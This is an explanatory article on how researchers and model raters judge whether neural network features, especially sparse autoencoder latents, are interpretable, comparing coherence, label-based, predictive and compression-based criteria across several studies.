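# What raters are asked when they judge whether a neural network feature is interpretable

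## What raters see, and four questions they can be asked

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network learns its behavior from data, so researchers have to work out afterwards what its internal parts do. One common approach is to split the network's internal activity into many separate units, look at the inputs that activate each unit, and ask a person or a language model whether the unit is "interpretable". Papers report the answers as percentages and average scores, but "interpretable" has no settled meaning. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) ran a rating study of this kind in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and remarked that the field had no consensus on how to measure interpretability. Raters have been asked at least four different questions, and the same unit can do well on one and badly on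 another.

### Neurons and latents

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers. Some layers apply a simple function to each number separately, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Researchers call each position in such a layer's list a neuron, and the number there at a given token is the neuron's activation. Zero means the neuron is inactive, and a high number means it responds strongly.

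Interpreting a network one neuron at a time sometimes works. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, point to neurons in image models that respond to curves, dog heads or cars. This has been harder with language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Someone who sees this neuron active at a token doesn't know which of the four kinds of text the model is processing. Researchers usually call such a neuron polysemantic.

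Citations and Korean may share something that people fail to see. Elhage and colleagues considered that possibility for an image neuron that responds to cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars. They could not rule it out, but thought it simpler to suppose that the network had grouped unrelated things together.

The superposition hypothesis offers one reason a network might do so. It holds that a model has more things to keep track of than it has neurons, and that because most of those things are rare, the model can represent each as a pattern across many neurons with only a little interference. Another reason does not depend on superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three the rest of the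 time, for an average loss (prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires in two situations.

If the meaningful units are patterns across neurons, it should be possible to look for the patterns directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that does this. It rebuilds the first network's activity as a sum:

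x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here x is the list of neuron activations at one token and b is a constant list. Each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each f(x) is a number that sets how much of that pattern to add. A pattern and its number together make up a latent, and f(x) is the latent's activation. (Many papers say "feature" where this reference says "latent".) The autoencoder computes f(x) as a weighted sum of the neuron activations and replaces any negative result with zero. Training adjusts the weights and the patterns to reduce both the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the latents' activations. Because training penalizes activation, most latents have an activation of zero at any given token, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse".

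Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion such lists and focused on a run that splits the 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. About eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Their largest autoencoder has about 34 million latents, and an average of fewer than 300 are active at each token.

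Neither of the two costs measures whether the latents are meaningful. An autoencoder can reconstruct well with latents that make no sense to anybody, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that the units it learns are "not necessarily interpretable", so somebody has to inspect them. Bricken and colleagues spent some time searching for a formula to replace human inspection, but reported that they trusted no metric more than human judgment.

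### The page a rater works from

Raters usually look at a web page, one per latent. The page consists mostly of short pieces of text on which the latent fired, with the highest-activating examples in the dataset at the top. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, use the top 20 and color each token by activation, from white for zero to orange for the strongest. The coloring matters because a latent that fires on the word "the" in physics papers and one that fires throughout physics papers can have much the same top examples, and raters can tell them apart only by the highlighted tokens.

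Further down, the rater sees examples from lower in the activation range. For their human ratings, Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and the latent's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each, so raters also saw text on which the latent was at half strength or barely active. Other researchers sort the activating examples by strength and divide them into deciles. The two methods can give quite different samples, because each decile holds a tenth of the examples, while an interval near the maximum may hold very few.

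The page also lists output tokens. A language model's last step at each token is to score every entry in its vocabulary for how likely it is to come next. Multiplying a latent's pattern by the model's later weights gives an estimate of how much the latent, when active, raises or lowers each score. Raters see the tokens with the largest estimated increases and decreases. This list is independent evidence in a way the examples are not, because the autoencoder is not trained on the model's outputs.

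The format has spread beyond Anthropic. The *sae vis announcement post* introduced an open-source library for making such pages, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an open-source visualizer as the interface for their raters. Neuronpedia, a public website, now lets visitors search more than 50 million latents and similar units. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, many of its pages also carry a label written by a language model, sometimes with a score for the label, and visitors can enter their own text to see whether the latent fires.

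One Neuronpedia page covers a latent in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The latent has two machine-written labels, "mentions of DNA and related concepts" and "references to DNA and its related concepts". The tokens it promotes most are "molecule", "molecules", "strand" and "polymer". The tokens it suppresses most are word fragments such as "owered" and "neapolis", from which a rater learns very little. The latent fires on 0.027% of tokens, or roughly one in 3,700.

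Raters of image models see pictures instead. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed participants nine natural images that strongly activate a latent, each overlaid with a heat map marking where the latent fires. Participants also saw a synthetic image generated to activate the latent as much as possible.

On all these pages, the top examples and the samples from lower down both come from inputs on which the latent fired. A rater therefore can't tell from these examples whether the latent sometimes fails to fire on inputs that fit its apparent theme.

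### Four questions

*Do these examples share one theme?* This question is about coherence, which is what people usually mean when they call a latent monosemantic. The rater needs only a handful of activating examples and does not have to put the theme into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this by mixing four activating examples with one text that does not activate the latent and asking the rater to find the intruder. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. In some studies, coherence is enough for a latent to count as interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, sets the threshold at an intruder accuracy of 0.5.

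A rater may sense a theme but be unable to name it. People who think naming matters use describability as their criterion and ask, *can you state the theme in a short label?* The rater again needs the examples, along with a text box. Elhage and colleagues describe an interpretable neuron as one that responds to "an articulable property of the input". Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked raters to decide whether any explanation fitted the latent's behavior, especially on its highest-activating examples, then type it in and choose "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". Colin and colleagues asked for a short description of what the image latent represents and a confidence rating on a five-point scale.

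A label that a rater wrote after looking at examples is still a guess about every other input. The predictability question tests that guess: *given only the label, can you tell where the latent will fire, or how strongly?* Raters see the label and some new texts, with all activations hidden. The method goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had a language model read an explanation of a neuron and estimate the neuron's activation token by token. Later versions mostly ask only whether the latent will fire. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which follows a standard benchmark, GPT-4o-mini receives a label and a set of unseen passages, picks those in which it expects the latent to fire, and is scored on its accuracy.

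A bad score on a label-based test is hard to interpret because either a vague label or a messy latent can cause it. Paulo and Belrose object to label-based scoring for this reason. Raters can also make predictions without a label. In a study by Colin and colleagues, some participants studied example images and then clicked where they expected the latent to fire in a new image.

*Does the same theme fit the weak, medium and strong activations?* To judge consistency across strengths, the rater has to see samples from the whole activation range and compare each with the same theme. Bricken and colleagues adopted this criterion because many polysemantic neurons look as if they have a single theme in their top examples, but show a mixture of themes at lower activations. Their rater therefore scored every interval separately on a 14-point rubric.

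Coherence doesn't guarantee that a latent has the same theme at every activation strength. Paulo and Belrose draw the four activating examples in each trial from the same decile, so a latent could in principle pass their test at every strength with one theme in the top decile and a quite different one in the bottom.

### The DNA latent

Bricken and colleagues describe in detail a latent they number A/1/2937. It fires on long strings of the capital letters A, T, C and G, the usual way of writing a DNA sequence. Nobody would have found it by studying individual neurons. Even for the neuron whose activations track the latent most closely, DNA makes up only a tiny fraction of the activating examples.

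Coherence is easy to judge for this latent. All ten random examples from its highest activation range, above 6.0, are DNA sequences. Bricken and colleagues ran no intruder test on it, but a rater could easily find the one ordinary sentence among four DNA sequences.

The label for A/1/2937 has to be "DNA sequences", because "DNA" alone would fit the GPT-2 latent on Neuronpedia just as well. A/1/2937 promotes tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC", while the GPT-2 latent promotes "molecule" and "strand". A rater given only "DNA" might well expect A/1/2937 to fire on a news story about a paternity test.

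For predictability, Bricken and colleagues wrote a small program to stand in for someone who knows only the label. It compares how likely a stretch of text is under two sources. The first picks A, T, C and G at random, with probability ¼ each. The second picks tokens at random, each as often as it appears in ordinary text. Suppose the tokens "AGT" and "GCC" each make up one in 100,000 ordinary tokens. The first source produces these six letters once in 4,096 tries, and the second produces the pair once in ten billion, so the program marks the string as DNA. It never scores a token by itself, since a token like "CAT" could come from DNA or from ordinary text.

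The program's yes-or-no verdicts have a correlation of 0.8 with the latent's activations, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. That is high for such a crude test, which could not reach 1 because a yes or no can't reflect how strongly the latent fires on different DNA strings. The correlation also depends on the program as much as on the latent. The same method gives only 0.38 for a latent that fires on base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and Bricken and colleagues attribute this mostly to the test being too broad.

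At lower activations, the latent often fires where the program finds no DNA. Bricken and colleagues read random examples at four levels of activation, including zero. In all but two of the disagreements, the latent was responding correctly to DNA, and the program missed it because the text included characters outside its strict four-letter alphabet. Some sequences contained spaces, as in "TGG AGT", and a single space makes the program fail. In another case, the latent fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", where the 5' marks one end of a strand. The punctuation is not DNA, but it comes just before DNA, and when the researchers switched the latent off, the model predicted the following letters less well. A rater who saw only the numbers, without these examples, might conclude that the latent does not track DNA at lower activations.

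In a disagreement in the other direction, the program found DNA but the latent did not fire. The text was DNA, and the latent began to fire one token later. It can miss the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only active latent, and the sum in the formula reduces to the constant and a single term. A human rater who knows that people write DNA with spaces would very likely have predicted this latent better than the program, and would have found the same theme in its weak and strong activations.

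So A/1/2937 meets all four criteria, and researchers who care about different criteria have no reason to disagree about it. But Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked it, along with latents for base64 and for Arabic and Hebrew script, because a simple program can recognize what these latents respond to. They could not have written such a program for most latents. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones include other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments. Whether that latent is interpretable depends on which of the four questions the rater is asked. Researchers disagree about latents like this one, which do not meet all four criteria.

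## The view that interpretable means the examples share one theme

Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if a person intuitively understands its meaning and can therefore tell examples that activate it from examples that don't. They base this definition on the fact that people can often see that several things belong together without being able to say what they have in common. They question many researchers' assumption that the meaning must also fit in a short phrase.

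People who hold this view also have a practical reason for leaving labels out. On a label-based test, a latent with a clear theme can score badly because its label is vague. The model that makes the predictions can also predict poorly from a good label, and the wording of the prompts affects the score. Two teams can therefore get different scores for the same latent, and a comparison of two autoencoders may end up measuring differences between their labels.

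*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) takes a related position. Because interpretability is hard to define exactly, the paper cites Wittgenstein and adopts a "pragmatic view", measuring human judgment instead of defining the term. If that is right, what counts as interpretable depends heavily on the task that researchers give people.

### The intruder task

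Paulo and Belrose adapted their task from a test of topic models, which use statistics to group words by subject. In 2009, Chang and colleagues asked people to find the word that did not belong among words from one topic. Paulo and Belrose use short texts instead of single words because many latents fire on several tokens in the same passage.

Each trial consists of four activating texts and one intruder. The four come from one randomly chosen decile and are each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens highlighted. The intruder comes from a pool of texts that activate other latents but not this one. It would stand out without highlights, so it also has highlighted tokens, chosen at random and about as many as the other texts have on average. A latent's score is the rater's accuracy at picking the intruder, averaged over the deciles, and guessing gives 20%.

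The latents came from four autoencoders trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. Paulo and Belrose did the human ratings themselves. They judged 56 latents, with 10 to 20 trials for most, and found the intruder 65% of the time. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. It was higher for strong activations than for weak ones.

It helps to correct these figures for lucky guesses. Suppose that a rater recognizes the intruder in a share p of the trials and guesses in the rest, with a success rate of c. Then:

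accuracy = p + (1 − p) · c, so p = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

With an accuracy of 65% and c at 20%, p is about 56%. By this estimate, the raters saw what set the intruder apart in a little over half the trials. That is far better than chance, but in many trials two specialists looking at four activating examples could not tell what the examples had in common.

Scores for individual latents are much less certain than the average. Someone who guesses at random on ten trials has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least three right, so a latent that scores 30% may have no recognizable theme. The raters had also designed the test and knew what kinds of themes latents tend to have, so people without that experience might do worse. In a smaller comparison on 40 latents, the scores of two human raters had a correlation of 0.87, although each latent had only three to five trials.

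Paulo and Belrose regard human judgment as the gold standard and accept model raters only as far as they agree with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the 56 latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores and were mostly lower. Paulo and Belrose find the lower scores reassuring, because a model that picked up on patterns too convoluted for people would have given higher scores than people did.

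Agreement with label-based scores was weaker. Human intruder accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with scores from fuzzing, a test in which a rater who has the label judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The correlation was 0.50 for detection, in which the rater uses the label to judge only whether the latent fires anywhere in a text. Dropping the label therefore changes which latents count as interpretable. The correlations alone don't show whether poor labels or an overly lenient intruder task cause the difference.

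### Choosing between two images

Vision researchers ran label-free tests before sparse autoencoders became popular. Borowski and colleagues introduced one in 2021 for units of image models, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used it on a much larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). A participant sees two sets of nine images, one that activates a unit very strongly and one that activates it very weakly, on opposite sides of the screen. The participant has to choose which of two new images, shown between the sets, activates the unit more, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

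Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers, covering 767 units in nine models. With natural images as references, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time. They did no better on newer and larger models than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

That was the easiest version of the task, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two of the models with slightly less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and a unit that scored well in the easy version did not necessarily score well in the harder one. The 80% therefore applies to the most extreme images, and people may understand much less of what a unit does at activations in between.

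The method is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Autoencoders often have far more latents than GoogLeNet has units, so researchers have a strong incentive to find a formula that can replace human raters.

### Which set looks more alike?

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) proposes such a formula and checks it against human judgments. A separate image model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the lists are compared for every pair of images. The score is the average similarity, with more weight given to pairs in which both images activate the latent strongly.

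For the check, crowd workers saw two grids of 16 images, each showing the top examples of one neuron or latent, and answered the question "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" The 71 workers answered 1,000 such questions, each decided by the majority of three answers. The majority chose the grid with the higher score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was about 56%, hardly better than chance, when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other, and over 90% when the scores were furthest apart.

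People and the formula mostly agree on which of two sets is more coherent. This doesn't show that either can detect a theme, since images that share a theme don't have to look alike. A latent that fires on objects that come in pairs might have shoes, headphones and twins among its top examples. Workers might well judge such a set unfocused, and the formula might rate it the same way, in which case they would agree but both be wrong. The workers also saw only top examples and did not have to predict anything, so their answers don't show whether they would recognize another activating image.

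The size of the score depends heavily on the image model used to compute it. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, compared three such models. The average similarity between two images is 0.52 in one of them, CLIP, and 0.07 in another, DINOv3. CLIP gave the highest scores whichever model the latents came from. The tables of Pach and colleagues show a similar gap, with the ordinary neurons of one model averaging 0.01 when DINOv2 supplies the similarities and 0.48 when CLIP does. The DINOv2 and CLIP scores agreed with the crowd to nearly the same degree, so the formula can still rank latents, but a score of 0.5 by itself means very little.

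Filus and Pokuciński's score does not use the outside image model. A latent scores well if the images that activate it also tend to activate the same other latents. In their example, images that activate a latent for bird wings would often contain beaks and feathers too. This may reward a predictable setting more than a single theme. A latent for the color red could fire on cars, apples and flags, which have little else in common, and get a low score despite being easy to understand. They compared their score with other formulas but did not test it on human raters.

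Paulo and Belrose tried a similar shortcut for text, using a small language model to measure whether activating examples resemble each other. The results correlated with human intruder accuracy at only 0.48. They suspect that the small model mostly compares whole passages and gives too little weight to the highlighted tokens.

### Tests and scales for model raters

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposes two tests in which the rater is Claude. The first, the contrastive test, was motivated by a common disappointment, such as when a latent that seems to be about flowers fires on a description of one flower but not another. A language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The researchers then take a latent that fires on only one of the sentences. Claude sees a selection of the latent's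 activating examples, with activation values, and predicts which sentence the latent fired on.

In the second test, the sort test, Claude sees the top examples of two latents and another text, and predicts which latent the text is more likely to activate. Anthropic wanted to find out whether a latent's strongest examples are a good guide to its other examples, and whether raters can tell closely related latents apart. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy in both tests.

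Neither test supplies a label, but in both, Claude is prompted to think step by step before it answers, so it can easily write its own label along the way. A person doing the intruder task can do the same silently. These tests avoid passing a label from one rater to another, but a success doesn't prove that the rater understood the latent without words.

Anthropic used the tests to compare six variants of the sparse autoencoder, with Claude 3 Haiku as the rater. The newer variants beat the original design but scored about the same as each other, and Anthropic thought the tests were probably too coarse to detect any differences among them. It also said the tests measure only one notion of interpretability.

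Rating scales can be coarser still. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, and had GPT-4o rate 768 of the latents. For each one, GPT-4o read the top 20 texts, wrote a description and gave a score:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Clear pattern, no exceptions |
| 4 | Clear pattern, one or two exceptions |
| 3 | Clear pattern overall, quite a few exceptions |
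| 2 | Broad theme without much structure |
| 1 | No discernible pattern |

GPT-4o has to write a description, but the score depends on how well the examples fit together, so the scale measures coherence. He and colleagues checked some of the latents by hand and confirmed that about 10% made no sense. They did not try to separate scores 2 to 5 because they found it difficult to distinguish them clearly.

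The scale may be part of the problem, because scores 3 to 5 depend on the number of exceptions, while a 2 depends on how loose the theme is. It isn't obvious whether a narrow theme with six exceptions should rank above a broad one with none, and a rater can often turn one into the other by redefining the theme. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet would probably get a 5 on this scale, because its weaker activations would not be among the 20 texts. He et al. acknowledge this limitation.

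Their manual check supports a yes-or-no result that around nine in ten latents have some theme in their top examples. On the full scale, they found no significant difference between two types of autoencoder, but this is weak evidence that the two are equally interpretable if people can't reliably tell a 2 from a 5.

### Being right by elimination

Tasks with a correct answer avoid the vagueness of a rating scale, but a rater can answer correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues raise this objection to the two-image task. In one of their example trials, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector, while the strongly activating images have no pattern that is easy to describe. A participant can choose correctly just by rejecting the new image that resembles the weakly activating ones.

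To measure how much this helps, they ran a control experiment on two of the models that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking (position 25,000 of 50,000), which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants who relied on understanding the unit should have dropped to 50%, but 62 participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 46 scored 53.6% on ViT-B/32. With 2,480 and 1,840 trials, neither result is likely to be due to chance.

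In the original study, ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32, 83% to 80%. Colin and colleagues compare each score with the model's own baseline from the control experiment. By that measure ViT-B/32 ranks higher, at 26 or 27 points above its baseline, depending on rounding, compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

This reversal depends on subtracting the baseline. Treating elimination as a better kind of guessing is at least as natural, and then the formula from the intruder task applies, with the baseline as c. For ResNet-50, p is (83 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 57.5%. For ViT-B/32, it is (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6), or 56.9%, so the two models are about equal. ResNet-50 has no clear lead under either method, and researchers should not compare raw accuracies from this task across models. But elimination doesn't explain most of the participants' success, since even for ResNet-50 it accounts for only 10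 of the 33 points above chance.

### Does the objection reach the intruder task?

The intruder task is less vulnerable to the shortcut that Colin and colleagues measured. That shortcut depends on a set of non-activating examples, from which the rater learns what the unit ignores. Each intruder trial has only one non-activating text, and it is not labeled as such.

Raters can still eliminate texts another way, by pairing similar ones. For example, a latent might fire equally often on Korean text and on HTTP requests, with the intruder taken from a recipe. The rater looks for the text that resembles none of the others. If the four activating examples are split two and two, or are all of one kind, only the recipe has no match. If they are split three to one, both the recipe and the single example of its kind have no match, and the rater has to guess between them.

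| Korean and HTTP examples | Probability | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| All four of one kind | 1/8 | 1 |
| Two of each | 3/8 | 1 |
| Three of one, one of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Overall, the rater succeeds 75% of the time, which is above the human average of 65%, even though the latent has two unrelated themes and is therefore polysemantic. With four equally common themes, the same strategy still gives about 46%, more than twice the rate of guessing. Real raters would miss some matches and score lower, but an accuracy of 50% or even 70% does not establish that a latent has a single theme. Scores above 80% are stronger evidence, though they don't exclude a minor second theme. A latent with one theme in nine tenths of its examples and another in the rest would score about 85%.

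A person who has learned "Korean or HTTP requests" can tell activating examples from non-activating ones, which is all that Paulo and Belrose require, so their definition is broader than coherence. A latent with two themes can also pass the sort test, because Claude can match the new text to either theme if both appear among the top examples. Claude may not even need to understand both latents in a pair, since a text that clearly doesn't fit one must belong to the other. The question Pach and colleagues put to crowd workers is stricter on this point, because a grid with two kinds of image is not focused on the same thing.

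The highlighting can also give the intruder away. Jedryszek and Crook measured this in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, where each example is a stretch of 33 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, centered on the point of strongest activation. When the intruder's highlights are in random positions, a program that sees only the positions can find it 80.4% of the time by choosing the stretch whose middle is not highlighted. When Jedryszek and Crook instead copied the intruder's highlights from another genuine example of the same latent, the program found it only 20.4% of the time. Paulo and Belrose used random highlights, but they don't report whether the activating token usually sits in the same place in their texts, so this cue may have helped their raters a lot or hardly at all.

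After that cue was removed, the rater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, seems to have relied mainly on which amino acid was highlighted. It found the intruder in 34.3% of 5,640 trials, and a simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids found it in 36.3%. Of the 17 latents that passed with Claude as the rater, 16 also passed with the rule. In the 150 trials where the intruder had the same main amino acid as the genuine examples, Claude's accuracy was 15.3%, no better than guessing. The instruction in the prompt to start from the amino acids probably increased Claude's reliance on them.

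Claude could reasonably call these latents coherent, since having the same amino acid highlighted is a shared theme. But ten of the 17 fire on their preferred amino acid only in certain contexts, such as where a protein binds zinc, and Claude could call them coherent without noticing the context. Similarly, if a text latent fires on "the" in physics papers, a rater can spot the intruder because a different word is highlighted, without noticing the physics. A better intruder would be a highlighted "the" from a cookbook. Jedryszek and Crook recommend the equivalent for proteins. The closest test for language models is Anthropic's contrastive test, which uses two nearly identical sentences.

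## The view that interpretable means the latent can be described in a short label

An intruder test gives each latent a score but no description of what the latent responds to, so another researcher who wants to know has to read the examples again. People who define an interpretable latent as one that can be described want a label because other researchers can search for it and check it against new inputs.

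Researchers also use labels to build larger explanations, which would otherwise be diagrams of numbered units. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced how Pythia-70M, a small open language model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some mark the boundaries of a phrase that separates the subject from its verb, and others promote one verb form.

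Marks and colleagues also used this kind of understanding to repair a classifier meant to identify people's professions from short biographies. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, and the classifier had mostly learned to detect gender. A person inspected the latents it relied on and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. To judge relevance, the person needed at least a rough label for each latent. Knowing only that a latent's examples belonged together would not have helped much.

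### One rule for most of the strongest activations

Elhage and colleagues tested whether changing the function that a model's neurons apply would make more of them interpretable. Three of the authors acted as raters. For each neuron, a rater skimmed about 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long and containing tokens on which the neuron fired strongly, with the activations highlighted in shades of red. After one to two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if "a single rule or category" explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The instructions gave the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music as examples of such a rule or category.

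The raters judged 660 neurons in random order, without knowing which design each came from. In models of 1 to 40 layers, they found about 35% of the ordinary neurons interpretable and about 60% of the neurons in the new design. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may have neurons for more sophisticated ideas, which people can't recognize in two minutes. If so, a longer time limit would have raised the figures without any change in the neurons. Elhage and colleagues claim only to measure whether a neuron is "interpretable at first glance".

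The raters had to find a rule but recorded only a yes or no, so nobody can check their rules afterwards. They also differed in how strict they were. One rater found about 20% of the ordinary neurons interpretable and the other two found about 40%, while all three were close to 60% for the new design. The new design therefore gained about 40 points with the first rater and about 20 with the other two, although all three were answering the same question. Elhage and colleagues had the impression that the first rater was less willing to ignore weak activations.

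### Writing the label down

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained 14 autoencoders on attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Two of the researchers together examined 30 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder and asked whether there was "a clear explanation" for each latent's behavior. They used the usual page of top 20 examples and some weaker ones, which also showed the earlier tokens that contributed most to the latent's activation.

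To count a latent as describable, they expected a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and also in examples that activated the latent more weakly. Between 60% and 97% of the latents passed, depending on the autoencoder, and the average over the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small was 80%. The sample excluded latents that never fired in 100,000 inputs.

With 30 latents per autoencoder, these percentages are rough. The 95% confidence interval is 41% to 77% for the layer that scored 60%, and 61% to 92% for a layer that scored 80%. Most of the differences between layers could be due to chance. Because the two authors rated together, their ratings also can't show how often they would have disagreed.

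Marks and colleagues asked for more. Their raters saw a latent's or neuron's top tokens and example texts, along with the output tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched the unit off. Each rater then wrote a description and gave two ratings from 0 to 100, one for interpretability and one for semantic complexity. The average interpretability ratings were:

| Units rated | Latents | Neurons |
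|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| The 30 with most influence on verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| The 30 with most influence on the profession classifier | 81.5 | 36.0 |

Latents did better than neurons in every row, but random latents averaged a middling 52.8. That average could come from many half-clear latents or from a mix of very clear and very unclear ones. The raters are described as crowdworkers, but they were recruited from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues expect that ordinary people would have disagreed more.

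The second rating is a good idea, because a latent for a single word and a latent for an abstract idea can be equally easy to describe. Someone comparing latents with neurons would want to know whether the latents were rated more interpretable partly because they respond to simpler things. The published table gives only the interpretability averages, so readers can't tell from it.

The written descriptions showed that raters often named the topic of the examples, such as politics, and overlooked the grammar, such as the latent firing on plural nouns. Ratings alone would not have revealed this mistake. It may help explain why latents from the profession classifier got much higher ratings than those involved in verb agreement, where the themes are often grammatical. A rater who writes "politics" for a latent that fires on plural nouns in political articles may feel quite confident in this short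 label, but it is wrong for most of the words in those articles.

### What "short" excludes

If a label can be any length, every latent has one, because a rater can list the examples. Such a list is accurate for those examples but doesn't help anyone predict how the latent responds to other inputs. The label "Korean text or HTTP requests" is short and could help someone predict where a neuron fires, but it describes a neuron with two unrelated themes.

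Before sparse autoencoders, some researchers constructed labels of this kind deliberately. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied 512 neurons in an image model that recognizes scenes. For each neuron, a program searched for a combination of up to ten concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that best matched the image regions where the neuron was most active. They scored the match by overlap:

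overlap = (area that fits the label and activates the neuron) / (area that does either)

Labels with one concept had an average overlap of 0.059, and labels with up to ten concepts averaged 0.099. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. The ten-part label, which included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, reached 0.17. A person can shorten this list to "sports fields, except football fields", which is a much better label than "bullring".

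Mu and Andreas read the ten-part labels of 128 neurons and judged that 31% of the neurons fired for at least some unrelated concepts. They also found 28 neurons whose labels seemed to combine unrelated words but which responded to something coherent. One was labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and all three have vertical rails. The program had no concept for vertical rails, so it listed things that have them. The program also keeps only the ten best partial labels at each step of its search, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this type of search can miss the best label.

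How short a label can be depends on the vocabulary the writer and reader share. Kissane and colleagues describe a latent with the label "'board' is next by induction". The latent fires on a token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text, such as "black" in a passage that has already mentioned a blackboard. Interpretability researchers call this kind of copying induction, so the five-word label is enough for them, but other readers need the longer explanation.

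### Counting bits instead of words

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a more principled measure of brevity. They imagine one person sending another a description of a model's internal activity, and prefer the description that takes the fewest bits while staying accurate to within some tolerance. They apply this to whole autoencoders. If L latents are active at a token, out of a total of D, and each activation value takes B bits, then:

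bits per token ≈ L · (B + log₂ D)

The log₂ D bits identify which latent is active. A GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active latents out of 25,000, and 7 bits per value, needs about 1,405 bits. A list corresponds to a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one latent is then active at a time, but identifying it takes almost 2,000 bits, and its value takes 7 more, for a total of about 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied B and log₂ D instead of adding them. At 2,006 bits, the list still needs more than the ordinary autoencoder, but by a much smaller margin. These totals exclude the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, which would be astronomical in number for the list.

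The same reasoning extends to labels. Suppose a latent fires on 20 out of 1,000 texts, ten in Korean and ten that are HTTP requests, and the other 980 contain neither. The sender has to tell the receiver which texts activate the latent. Sending a word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, and pointing to one of the 1,000 texts takes about 10. After sending a label, the sender has to point out every text that the receiver would get wrong from the label.

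| Description | Bits for words | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Korean text or HTTP requests" | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| "Korean text" | 32 | 100 | 132 |
| A list of the 20 texts | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| "Text" | 16 | 9,800 | 9,816 |

With a million texts in the same proportions, the first label would still take 80 bits, and the list would take about 400,000. "Text" is the shortest description but needs by far the most bits in total, because the receiver would expect the latent to fire on everything. Counting bits therefore gives a reason to reject both lists and the vague labels that a simple word limit would encourage.

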